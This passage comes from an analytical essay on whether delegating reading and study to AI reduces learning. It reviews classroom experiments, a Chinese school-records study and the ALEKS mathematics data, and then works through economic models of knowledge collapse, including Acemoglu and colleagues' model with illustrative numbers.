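| Browsing without a particular need | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing sources by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

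Mittal and colleagues treat these counts as a rough guide to where the groups differed, and do not claim that the habits caused the difference in scores. The contrast in habits still matters for the humanities, because browsing and comparing sources, which few people trying to eat better care about, are a large part of a historian's training.

Students' reading habits may also change as they keep using AI. *Supporting Students' Reading and Cognition with AI* (2025) covers 124 sessions in which undergraduates used AI on course readings, and over several weeks they began to read more passively. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* describes an eight-week study of 15 undergraduates, who would read AI summaries in place of the texts. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, and students often read less carefully as a term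 goes on, with or without AI.

### From short passages to poems and books

In the experiment closest to humanities reading, *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026), 400 American adults read three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". After reading each poem on their own, they picked out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and an element of style, and explained the effect of each in two or three sentences. As they wrote, some could see one interpretation by GPT-4o, some could see three, and some had none.

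Two graders with English degrees marked the answers on a five-point scale. People who could see one AI interpretation scored 0.87 points higher on the quality of their own interpretations, and those who could see three scored 0.59 points higher. Seeing one interpretation also made people enjoy the poems more, but only if they had never taken a college humanities course. Seeing three did not increase enjoyment, and it made experienced readers less confident. One participant called the AI "a threat that I had to do better than".

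The AI had answered the same questions as the participants, so they could borrow from its answers, and Zhi and colleagues did not test them without the AI afterwards. They may still have learned from its example, as people did in the cover-letter experiments, because a good interpretation of a poem points to particular words.

Books are different, mainly because of their length. A monograph of 100,000 words is about 260 times as long as the apartheid passage. A pupil can see all 386 words of the passage while a chatbot explains one of them, so the help adds to the reading. With a monograph, a chatbot saves time because the reader skips most of the book. The things a reader has to connect are also further apart. The apartheid passage requires connecting sentences, while Ulrich connected diary entries written years apart. Persistence probably matters more too, since a reader who skips one SAT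 question goes on to the next, while one who gives up on a book at page 40 never reaches the evidence.

AI could also be more helpful with harder texts. Kreijkes and colleagues adapted their passages for Year 10 pupils, a few of whom said they did not know what to ask the chatbot. A first-year student reading an unadapted eighteenth-century diary or page of Kant might get much more from an explanation. Experiments on easy texts may therefore understate both the benefits and the harms of reading with AI.

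In all of these experiments the researchers also set the questions, whereas a historian reading a diary has to find her own.

### What an experiment on a whole book would need

Contractor and Reyes compared earlier experiments, accepting only those that assigned people at random, included a group without AI, had participants take a test of learning unaided, and had at least 50 participants, all of them students. The experiments with SAT passages, fractions and poems would not qualify because their participants, recruited online, were not all students.

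An experiment on reading a book would need at least three groups. The first would read the book and take notes, the second would read it while asking a chatbot questions about it, and the third would receive an agent's memo with selected quotations. The researchers would have to record how much each student read, because some in the second group would stop reading and some in the third would find the book and read it. The text would also have to be new to the model, so a newly opened archive would be better than Ballard's diary.

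Weeks later, all the students would work without AI. They might explain the book's argument, interpret a passage that the memo had left out, and say what evidence would count against the author. If the students were reading an archive, the researchers could include a series of letters that stops without explanation and see who notices. Several historians would mark the answers without knowing which group each student was in, and would report their disagreements instead of averaging their marks.

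The numbers are the hardest part. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly

16 / *d*²

people. A difference of 0.4 SD, like the one between notes and the chatbot, needs about 100 students in each group. A difference of 0.2 SD needs about 400, or 1,200 for all three groups, which is 80 seminars of 15. If as many dropped out as in the nutrition study, the researchers would have to recruit more than 2,500.

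The experiment would need fewer students if each one read two books in different ways, as the English pupils did with their two passages, because each student would be compared with herself. But six weeks with an agent may change how a student reads the second book, and if persistence does decline with use, that carry-over is one of the effects the experiment should measure.

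## Long-run records from schools and workplaces

Nobody has yet run an experiment that followed students for months as they read whole books. But schools, colleges and hospitals keep records over such periods, and researchers have started to search them for the effects of AI. The people in these records mostly decided for themselves when to start using AI and what to use it for, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what AI caused.

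### Thirty months in one Chinese county

The largest record comes from secondary schools. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18), about 90 per cent of those in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied their marks for homework, monthly closed-book exams, and the entrance exams for senior high school (the Zhongkao) and university (the Gaokao). Pupils collected and handed in homework on a digital platform, so the researchers could estimate how long each assignment took.

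In June 2025 the bureau asked pupils which month they had first used generative AI in. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with their AI apps. About 80 per cent had used generative AI by that June.

The researchers compared each adopter's change with the change among pupils who never adopted, a method called difference-in-differences. For pupils who first used AI in month *g*, the effect by a later month *t* is

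(adopters' score in *t* − adopters' score in *g* − 1) − (never-adopters' score in *t* − never-adopters' score in *g* − 1)

Suppose pupils who started using AI in October 2024 averaged 100 that September and 80 the following April, while pupils who never used it went from 100 to 98. The adopters' scores fell by 20 points, but 2 of those points probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as harder exam papers, so the estimated effect of AI use is −18 points. Comparing pupils with their own past scores also removes lasting differences between the groups, but it does not remove the effects of anything else that happened only to the adopters at about the time they started.

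Before adoption, the two groups had almost identical scores and trends. Afterwards they diverged:

| Outcome | Full effect of adopting AI | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | up 18% | about 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes | about 6 months |
| Monthly exams | down 20% | about 6 months |
| University entrance exam | down 18% | about 2 years |
| Senior high school entrance exam | down 24% | about 2 years |

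The percentages are shares of the average score among pupils not yet using AI. Entrance exams cover several years of work, so a pupil who started using AI a few months earlier had learned most of the material without it. Among all adopters, including recent ones, entrance scores in June 2025 were down by only 7 per cent.

The 18 and 24 per cent figures therefore come from pupils who had started using AI by June 2023, when few pupils used it. ChatGPT was blocked in mainland China, though some people reached it through a VPN. Doubao, which became one of the most popular apps, did not launch until that August. Pupils who found a way to use AI this early may not have been typical.

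### Chinese fell least, politics and geography most

The subject nearest to reading and writing lost least, and politics and geography lost most. The researchers also give the effect on mathematics in standard deviations, 0.84 SD, and the other figures in the last column come from the same calculation, which divides each fall by the spread of scores in the subject:

| Subject | Pupils reporting AI use in it | Fall in monthly exam scores | Fall in SDs |
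|---|---|---|---|
| History, politics and geography (average) | 30–40% | 27% | about 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 66% | 22% | 0.84 |
| English | 55% | 17% | about 0.7 |
| Chinese | 30–40% | 9% | about 0.4 |

Even the smallest loss is as large as the gap between English pupils who took notes and those who used a chatbot. The loss in Chinese may have been smaller because pupils speak and read it all day, and an exam in one's first language draws on skills built since early childhood. An exam in history or politics depends more on what the class covered that term. If this is the reason, delegation might do less harm to a student's general ability to read and write than to her knowledge of the period she is studying, and Ulrich needed both.

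The falls in scores do not match how much pupils used AI in each subject. At most half of the AI users used it for geography or politics (40 per cent of all pupils, against 80 per cent who used AI at all). If only their scores had fallen, the drop would have had to be more than 50 per cent to produce an average fall of 27 per cent. Either pupils who had AI do their mathematics also worked less in every other subject, or something besides AI lowered all their marks.

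### Who lost

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils asked AI to do, so they inferred it from the time spent on homework. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The researchers counted AI users who finished faster as outsourcing the work to AI, and those who took less than 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. By this measure, 81 per cent of pupils who had used AI for more than five months outsourced their homework, and 50 per cent did so fully. Their homework marks were very high, about what AI tools score on similar questions, and their exam marks were very low.

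At most about 40 per cent of all pupils had stopped doing their own homework. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay on the study, puts the share at about half, but that figure applies only to established AI users, who were part of the 80 per cent of pupils who had adopted AI.

The other fifth of established users scored about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time on homework, 50 to 65 minutes. But the average non-user spent 64 minutes, and non-users who spent less time got lower exam marks, so these AI users had a small loss compared with the average non-user. In an email quoted in the essay, Strömberg said that only four pupils spent more than 65 minutes on homework once they had used AI for over five months.

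Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5 per cent in monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 per cent. The best third of pupils, judged by their scores before AI, lost 24 per cent and the weakest third 16 per cent. Younger pupils lost 24 per cent and older ones 17 per cent. Teachers told the researchers that senior high school pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI.

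### Did AI cause the fall?

Pupils had to date their first use of AI from memory or an app's records, in some cases more than two years later. Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in these dates do not undermine the main result. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their marks would have started to fall before those dates, but this did not happen. Dates that were too early would only make the fall look slower.

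One group is hard to fit into this account. Some pupils said that they had started using AI in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and their exam scores were already down by about 25 per cent in early 2023. The AI tools that existed in October 2022 were much weaker, and few people in China could use them, so they do not explain such a large fall. If the pupils gave the wrong date and started later, that does not explain why their scores fell so early.

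Pupils also chose whether to adopt AI. Adopters resembled non-adopters in family income, earlier marks and most other respects, but a pupil who had lost interest in school might have turned to AI and stopped studying in the same month. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere, since their children's marks tend to drop sharply. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such shocks were common, they would show up among pupils without AI too, and only five of those pupils ever had their marks fall by 20 per cent within six months. This is good evidence that shocks don't explain the whole effect, but they could still explain part of it. Five is also a surprisingly low number for thousands of teenagers over 30 months.

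The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A fall of 20 per cent in the monthly average equals 1.4 SD, enough to put the average adopter below about 92 per cent of non-adopters. The effect is this large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects evens out good and bad results, which narrows the spread and makes the SD smaller. Within a single subject the effect is roughly half as large. The researchers compare their result with an experiment in Turkey in which a GPT-4 assistant cut mathematics exam scores by 17 per cent. But that fall was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics.

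It is also large relative to the study time pupils gave up. Outsourcing saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week out of about 43, or 5 to 6 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues point out that practice questions teach more per hour than other kinds of study, and that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably do the same with smaller tasks. A new phone could also be involved, since most pupils used AI through apps, and a phone that runs them also runs games and videos.

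The exams seem sound. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that the paper gives little information about their quality, and teachers wrote and marked the monthly exams for their own pupils. But adopters also lost 23 per cent in exams that were the same for the whole county, and outside examiners set and marked the entrance exams.

The evidence that AI lowered these pupils' exam marks is strong, but the estimates of how much are less reliable and may not apply elsewhere. All the pupils lived in one county, in a school system centred on two exams, and unlike university history students, none had chosen what to study. The loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent in June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted.

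### Word problems and graph problems

A study that did not depend on anyone's memory found a similar pattern among American students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. It compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem about speeds or mixtures into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Graph problems require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so they were much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students were using AI to skip the work, they should have sped up only on word problems.

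The researchers followed 3.2 million attempts from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters this compounds to

1 − 0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.27

or about 27 per cent. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, and there was none in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI. In college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when nobody was watching, but not when a supervisor was present.

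To see whether students had learned less, the researchers looked at questions that the placement test assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student who used to get 80 per cent right had odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a fall from 80 to about 60 per cent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 per cent, not 25.

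The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is imprecise, and the true fall in odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The 85 per cent rise in the odds in unsupervised tests is more persuasive. Worse teaching or the after-effects of the pandemic would have lowered scores in both settings, whereas students who used AI whenever they could would do better in unsupervised tests and worse in supervised ones. Still, the researchers never observed anyone using AI, and they could not link a student's practice to the same student's test. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

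Humanities courses have no graph problems, and almost everything a philosophy student reads or writes is text that she can paste into a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course, a fifth of whom relied heavily on AI for every written assignment. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied using it.

A randomised trial at a large American public university avoids the bias that arises when students choose for themselves whether to use AI. According to its abstract, quoted in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), the trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in several disciplines. In sections with an AI tutor built into the course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower than in other sections of the same course, and activity on the course website was 0.90 SD lower. Activity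 may have fallen simply because students asked the tutor what they would otherwise have looked up. The fall in grades is more worrying because the tool was meant for tutoring, although a final grade usually includes coursework and so is not an unaided test.

Support for the opposite view has weakened. A 2025 review of 51 studies found large gains in learning from ChatGPT, but its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it nearly a year later over doubts about its findings, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

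### Adults who already have the skill

Trained scholars are more at risk of losing a skill than of failing to learn one, and Rismanchian thinks he lost one. He told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that he had used ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers. After several months, he said, "I realized that I cannot write anymore." He stopped using it for writing but kept using it for code.

The best-known measurements come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who had begun to use AI that points out possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). If this was because the doctors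 had become worse at spotting adenomas, they were missing about one in five of the cases they would once have found.

Critics have given several reasons to doubt this. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study had only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking, which also affects how many they find. Other measures, such as the number of advanced growths found, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not help doctors find more growths, so it is not obvious what help they could have come to depend on.

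Even if the doctors did lose some skill, their case applies only partly to a trained scholar. Both jobs depend on noticing something that nobody has pointed out. A historian who lets an agent pick out the interesting entries in a register might become slower to see that a prisoner's death is missing, much as a doctor might stop searching the edges of the screen. But the doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves, while a historian who receives a memo may not open the register at all, so she would get less practice than they did. She would, however, keep strengths such as decades of knowledge about the period, at least for a while. Any decline could go unnoticed for years, because nobody counts what historians overlook the way hospitals count adenomas.

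Pilots may be a better comparison. According to research summarised by Margondai and colleagues, pilots used to automation largely keep their manual skills, but their minds wander more and they become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. A scholar affected in the same way would read old handwriting and write good sentences as well as ever, but would be slower to notice when a summary doesn't fit the sources. A history department could test for this by giving its members an unfamiliar set of documents with known gaps, then a similar set after a year of working with agents.

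### What one-off surveys can't show

Other evidence about adults comes from surveys that question each person only once. Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. He attributed the link to cognitive offloading. But people who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to use AI and hand more of their thinking over to it. Young people may also score differently for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having had less education.

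Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. The survey measured how much thought people said they put into particular tasks, not how well they can think. Someone who trusts AI to fix the spelling in an email and does not check the result closely has not lost any ability to think. People probably also trust AI more with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

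To show decline, researchers would have to test the same people at least twice. A study of satellite navigation did this over three years and found that spatial memory declined more in people who relied more on GPS, though they may have differed in other ways too. No study of comparable length exists for AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that the early AI studies, including Gerlich's, do not establish a decline that lasts after people stop using AI.

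### Calculators

Earlier tools also frightened people, and the calculator has the best record. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one by Hembree and Dessart of 79 classroom studies (1986) and one by Ellington of 54 (2003). Both found that pupils who used calculators generally became better at calculation and problem solving. The exceptions matter for AI. Hembree and Dessart found that sustained use in grade 4, when children are still learning arithmetic, seemed to hold back the average pupil's basic skills. In Ellington's review, pupils clearly gained when they could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no harm.

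Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is a different kind of tool from a calculator. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the answer makes sense, but a chatbot can make those decisions too. Margondai and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven. They also point to 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology were less likely to develop cognitive impairment, though healthy people may find it easier to keep using computers.

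The calculator studies also took place in lessons, where a teacher decided when pupils could use calculators. The Chinese pupils used AI at home unsupervised, so some of the difference in results may come from supervision rather than the tool. The calculator studies are therefore a better guide to seminars where the teacher sets rules for AI than to those where students use it as they like.

### Reading was falling already

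Reading was declining well before people could delegate it to chatbots. In the United States, the National Endowment for the Arts found that the share of adults who had read at least one book for pleasure in the past year fell from 54.6 per cent in 2012 to 48.5 per cent in 2022. Among 13-year-olds, the share who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in the national assessment that ran from October to December 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. The American Time Use Survey, which asks people what they did on a given day, shows the longest decline, from 28 per cent reading for pleasure that day in 2004 to 16 per cent in 2023.

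None of these figures measures how well people read difficult texts, and reading for pleasure is not the same as studying. Still, they mean that a professor whose students read less well than those of ten years ago cannot blame AI alone. Students who already found it hard to read a whole book may be the most likely to ask AI for a summary, so the older decline could be speeding up the use of AI.

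To tell the two apart, researchers need a comparison that shares the older trend but does not involve AI. Pupils who never adopted AI served this purpose in China, and graph problems did in the ALEKS study. Both comparisons are disappearing, since only a fifth of the Chinese pupils were still without AI in June 2025 and agents that can operate a web browser can increasingly do graph problems. Universal adoption would leave no comparison, so the effects would become harder to measure as they spread.

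## Economic models of a society in which everyone delegates

If everyone delegated to AI agents, researchers would have no comparison group. Economists could still model the effects by starting from assumptions about how people learn. Such a model shows which assumptions matter most, and so what researchers would need to measure, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

In 1988, Rogers published a paradox about animals that can either learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort. Copying is advantageous while many others are still learning, so copiers multiply. But the environment keeps changing, and as learners become rarer, copiers more often pick up outdated behaviour. Eventually copying has no advantage over learning, and the average animal is no better off than if none could copy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025)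 applies this paradox to people who learn from AI.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI that gives everyone better advice can leave people worse off than before, because it removes their reason to do the learning that the whole community relies on.

### Two kinds of knowledge

In the model, every task requires two estimates. One is about something that matters to everybody, such as how financial markets work or how a disease develops. The other is about the person's own case, such as her tolerance for risk or one patient's symptoms. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first kind general knowledge, a stock that a community shares and later learners build on. In Ulrich's work on Ballard's diary, general knowledge would include how New England households were run, and the question about her own case would be who was doing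 the washing in June 1792.

A person who works on her own problem finds an answer and also adds a little to what the community knows. Economists call this benefit to others an externality. Her addition is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. The AI in the model answers her problem but adds nothing to what the community knows.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. A higher precision means a smaller likely error. X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. Her expected payoff is

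Δ_G · G(X) + Δ_X · G(X) · G(Y) − e^α / α

where

Y = prior precision + λ_I · e + T

Here e is effort, T is the AI's accuracy, and λ_I is how much a unit of effort teaches her about her own case. G(X) is the chance that an estimate of precision X falls within one unit of the truth. For normally distributed errors, G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Δ_G is the value of getting only the general question right, and Δ_X is the extra value of also getting her own case right. There is no term for knowing only her own case, because the model assumes that such knowledge is useless without a general framework. The last term is the cost of effort.

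She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

Δ_X · λ_I · G(X) · g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

The function g is the slope of G, so g(Y) is how much a little more precision raises her chance of success. This slope falls as Y grows. Better general knowledge makes people work harder because it makes their own findings more useful, while better AI makes them work less because they already have most of the answer.

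The shared stock then changes from one period to the next:

1/X(next) = S + 1/(X + K · e)

K combines how much each person's effort adds to general knowledge with how many people pool their findings. S is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date, for instance because new diseases appear. If nobody makes any effort, 1/X rises by S each period and X shrinks towards zero.

### An illustration

Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so this example uses invented numbers only to illustrate how the equations behave. It sets α to 1.2, the prior precision to 0.25, S to 0.1, K to 41, λ_I and Δ_X to 1, and Δ_G to 0. With these values, expected output before subtracting the cost of effort is the chance of getting both estimates right.

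Without AI, people choose an effort of about 0.065 and X settles near 4. The law of motion confirms this, since 0.1 + 1/(4 + 41 × 0.065) is about 0.25, which is 1/4. Then an AI of accuracy 2 arrives, and everyone uses it:

| | X | Right on the general question | Right on one's own case | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.0 | 95% | 43% | 0.41 |
| When AI arrives | 4.0 | 95% | 87% | 0.83 |
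| 10 periods later | 0.80 | 63% | 87% | 0.54 |
| 23 periods later | 0.39 | 47% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 50 periods later | 0.19 | 34% | 87% | 0.29 |

Output doubles at first, so people have good reason to welcome the AI. But their effort falls by a factor of about 17,000, from 0.065 to about 0.000004. The AI raises each person's precision about her own case from about 0.3 to 2.25, which makes further precision worth only about a seventh as much as before. With α at 1.2, effort varies with the fifth power of its reward, so this drop in reward nearly eliminates effort. From then on people add almost nothing to the shared stock. The AI's advice is as accurate after 50 periods as at the start, but people are less and less able to use it.

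Output returns to its starting level after 23 periods, each with a new cohort of people. The model does not specify the length of a period. The return takes 23 years if a cohort is one year's intake of students, and more than five centuries if it is a generation.

The result depends heavily on α. If α is 2, so that effort changes only in proportion to its reward, and every other number stays the same, X is about 6.9 without AI and settles at 4.3 with it. Output rises from 0.56 to 0.84 and stays there. General knowledge still declines, but the gain from better advice outweighs the loss.

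### When general knowledge collapses

The elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly effort responds to its reward, is 1/(α − 1) in this model. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a community whose general knowledge is close to zero will lose the rest if the elasticity is above 4 and recover if it is below 4. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. In the first example the elasticity is 5, so if X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but the effort made falls to less than a fifth.

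If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much general knowledge the community starts with. In the example, if the accuracy is above about 0.25, general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Below that accuracy, it survives if it starts above a tipping point. The tipping point rises with accuracy, from about 0.002 without AI to about 0.12 with an AI of accuracy 0.2.

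Moderately accurate AI can be good for people in the long run. After subtracting the cost of effort, the long-run payoff in the example is 0.37 with no AI, 0.41 with an accuracy of 0.1 and 0.39 with an accuracy of 0.2. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the research centre that published the paper, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". It adds that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. In the formal result, however, the long-run payoff eventually falls towards zero if the AI's accuracy keeps rising without limit, even when the elasticity is below 4.

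### The authors' remedies

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy. If general knowledge has fallen too low, regulators would first suppress all AI recommendations, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of knowledge. Once that stock is safely above the tipping point, regulators would allow AI recommendations again but permanently cap their accuracy at the best long-run level by adding random noise. A community that already has enough general knowledge could skip the first phase.

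The other remedy is to pool people's findings better. In the model this always helps, because each person's effort then adds to the knowledge of more people, and the larger stock makes further effort worthwhile. But the benefit grows slowly. In the example, pooling the findings of ten times as many people raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain only from about 0.25 to about 0.6, still far below 2.

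In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) doubt that the accuracy cap is practical, because no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse and international regulators would struggle even to define accuracy, let alone verify it. They consider sector-by-sector rules more feasible, since some professions already restrict how their members give advice, but think better pooling is the more promising remedy. The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that the problem goes beyond AI, because markets already pay for predictions about individuals and pay little for checking, replication and public argument. He wants universities, public agencies and communities of validators to maintain knowledge that anyone can audit, though he doubts that all of them are still trusted enough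 to do so.

A cap on accuracy would be especially awkward in the humanities, which have no scale for measuring it. A university could set a similar limit by choosing when students may ask an agent for an answer. The assistant that gave hints by default in the experiment with British adults is closer to this than a deliberately worse model would be. Students with access to a better tool at home would get round either limit.

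### The missing older generation

Everyone in the model lives for one period and learns only to solve a problem of their own. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older people whose main work is to maintain the knowledge others need. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, citing the argument of the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues that women past childbearing age have shaped human evolution by providing for their dependents. These older people do not work for the private reward that AI takes away, so they would go on contributing when younger people stopped.

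Robbins notes that the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues already contains the mathematics for this. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period without human effort, so the stock of knowledge never falls to zero. A group of senior scholars would have the same effect.

With the invented numbers, this objection looks strong. If, after the AI arrives, a small group keeps adding 1 per cent of what everyone together used to add, X settles at about 0.5 and output at about 0.45, slightly above its level before AI. At 10 per cent, X settles at about 1.5 and output at 0.68. A few dedicated people could therefore prevent the collapse and even preserve most of the gain.

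The people whose fixed contribution prevents collapse must be replaced as they retire. If students delegate the work that would have trained them for this role, the group shrinks with each retirement and its contribution falls. Robbins's proposal of permanent posts for experienced people who audit what AI produces would help as long as there are experienced people to appoint. Models of apprenticeship address this problem directly, because they describe how juniors learn from experts while AI does the junior work.

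### AI that adds to general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to the shared stock of knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has given biologists knowledge that anyone can use. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model adds a term for AI's contribution. If that contribution grows fast enough as AI becomes more accurate, general knowledge can rise instead of falling.

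Acemoglu and colleagues had already examined both possibilities in extensions to their paper. If AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of general knowledge, that stock cannot collapse to zero, but more accurate advice still leaves people with less of it than less accurate advice would. If AI gets better at pooling human findings as it becomes more accurate, general knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless the pooling improves very quickly. With α at 1.2, preventing this would require each extra unit of accuracy to multiply the number of people whose findings are pooled by about 12. Neither extension covers Kallel and El Louadi's case, in which AI's own discoveries grow with its accuracy.

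How much AI adds depends on whether its results can be checked. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can generate real novelty in games, algorithm design and formal proof, where a program can verify the result. They expect less where checking is slow, as it is in most of the humanities, because AI might then be learning from its own mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra added something new when it identified the author of an album at Yale, and historians could check the answer against the diary it found. A diary can't confirm an interpretation in the same way, such as the claim that "my house up in arms" shows how Ballard felt about her house.

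AI agents may also be limited in their choice of questions. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that 90.4 per cent of AI-generated research ideas had a new method, but only 10.5 per cent had a question absent from the papers the AI was given as a starting point. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences. This may mean that AI would also raise more new questions in the humanities, or that old questions are easier to rephrase as new ones in fields with less fixed vocabulary. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

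### How much people would stop learning

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the argument depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary greatly, because doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and some people enjoy their subject, while others learn only what they need to finish a task. They suggest measuring it by following teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what people contribute in public, such as explanations and documentation. This would measure only the short-run response.

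The evidence for the model is mixed. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that were less affected. This fits the model, since people who get answers privately no longer leave public ones behind. But some of the discussion may have moved to places that researchers cannot see. Kallel and El Louadi would count it against the model if people used the time AI saved them to add to public knowledge in other ways. The Middlebury students also put the time they saved to other use, drafting less and reading more, but their reading added nothing to anyone else's knowledge.

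In the school records from China, adopters cut the time they spent on each assignment by about 30 per cent, a large response but far short of the near-total withdrawal in the first illustration. That figure is an average over pupils who reacted very differently, and a single elasticity cannot describe a class in which some pupils stop working and others carry on as before.

Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether AI's recommendations get worse as the human knowledge behind them declines, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, however, the AI's accuracy is fixed, and people fail because they can no longer make use of good advice. AI that stayed accurate for decades would therefore count against the simplified version but not against the original. A better test of the original would be whether people with equally good AI advice make worse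 decisions as their own general knowledge declines.

Other models drop the assumption that each cohort starts afresh. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one person whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and who delegates more whenever the AI seems to do better than she does. Losing skill leads her to delegate more, which erodes her skill further, so two people who start with slightly different skills can end up far apart. More capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance lowers the long-run distribution of skill across a workforce. That result follows almost directly from the assumption that AI and effort are perfect substitutes, which does not hold for a student who asks AI to criticise her draft.

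### Which humanities knowledge fits the model

Acemoglu and colleagues take their examples from investment, medicine and software, so applying the model to the humanities is a matter of inference.

The model best fits knowledge held mainly by people, such as the ability to read a difficult script, a feel for how officials in a certain period phrased things, and a sense of what an archive should contain but doesn't. Scholars mostly acquire such knowledge while working on something else. Ulrich learned how the Ballard household ran because she wanted to explain some laundry counts, and other historians could then use what she had found. A student who gets her answer from an agent's memo may never learn what she would have picked up while looking for it. This knowledge also needs constant renewal, since it disappears when the people who have it retire without teaching it.

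The assumption that specific answers are worthless without general knowledge holds fairly well too, as Waddington's exchange with ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz* suggests.

Printed and digitised sources fit the model less well. An edition of Ballard's diary does not go out of date the way a medical treatment does, and a library keeps it whether or not anyone reads it this year. In the equations, this would mean a smaller S. If S were 0.01 instead of 0.1 and hardly anyone made an effort, the fall that takes 10 periods in the illustration would take 100. A community could then neglect a subject for a long time and still recover it from the books. Nobody had been able to read Linear B for three thousand years when Michael Ventris and others deciphered it in the twentieth century from documents alone, though it took them decades.

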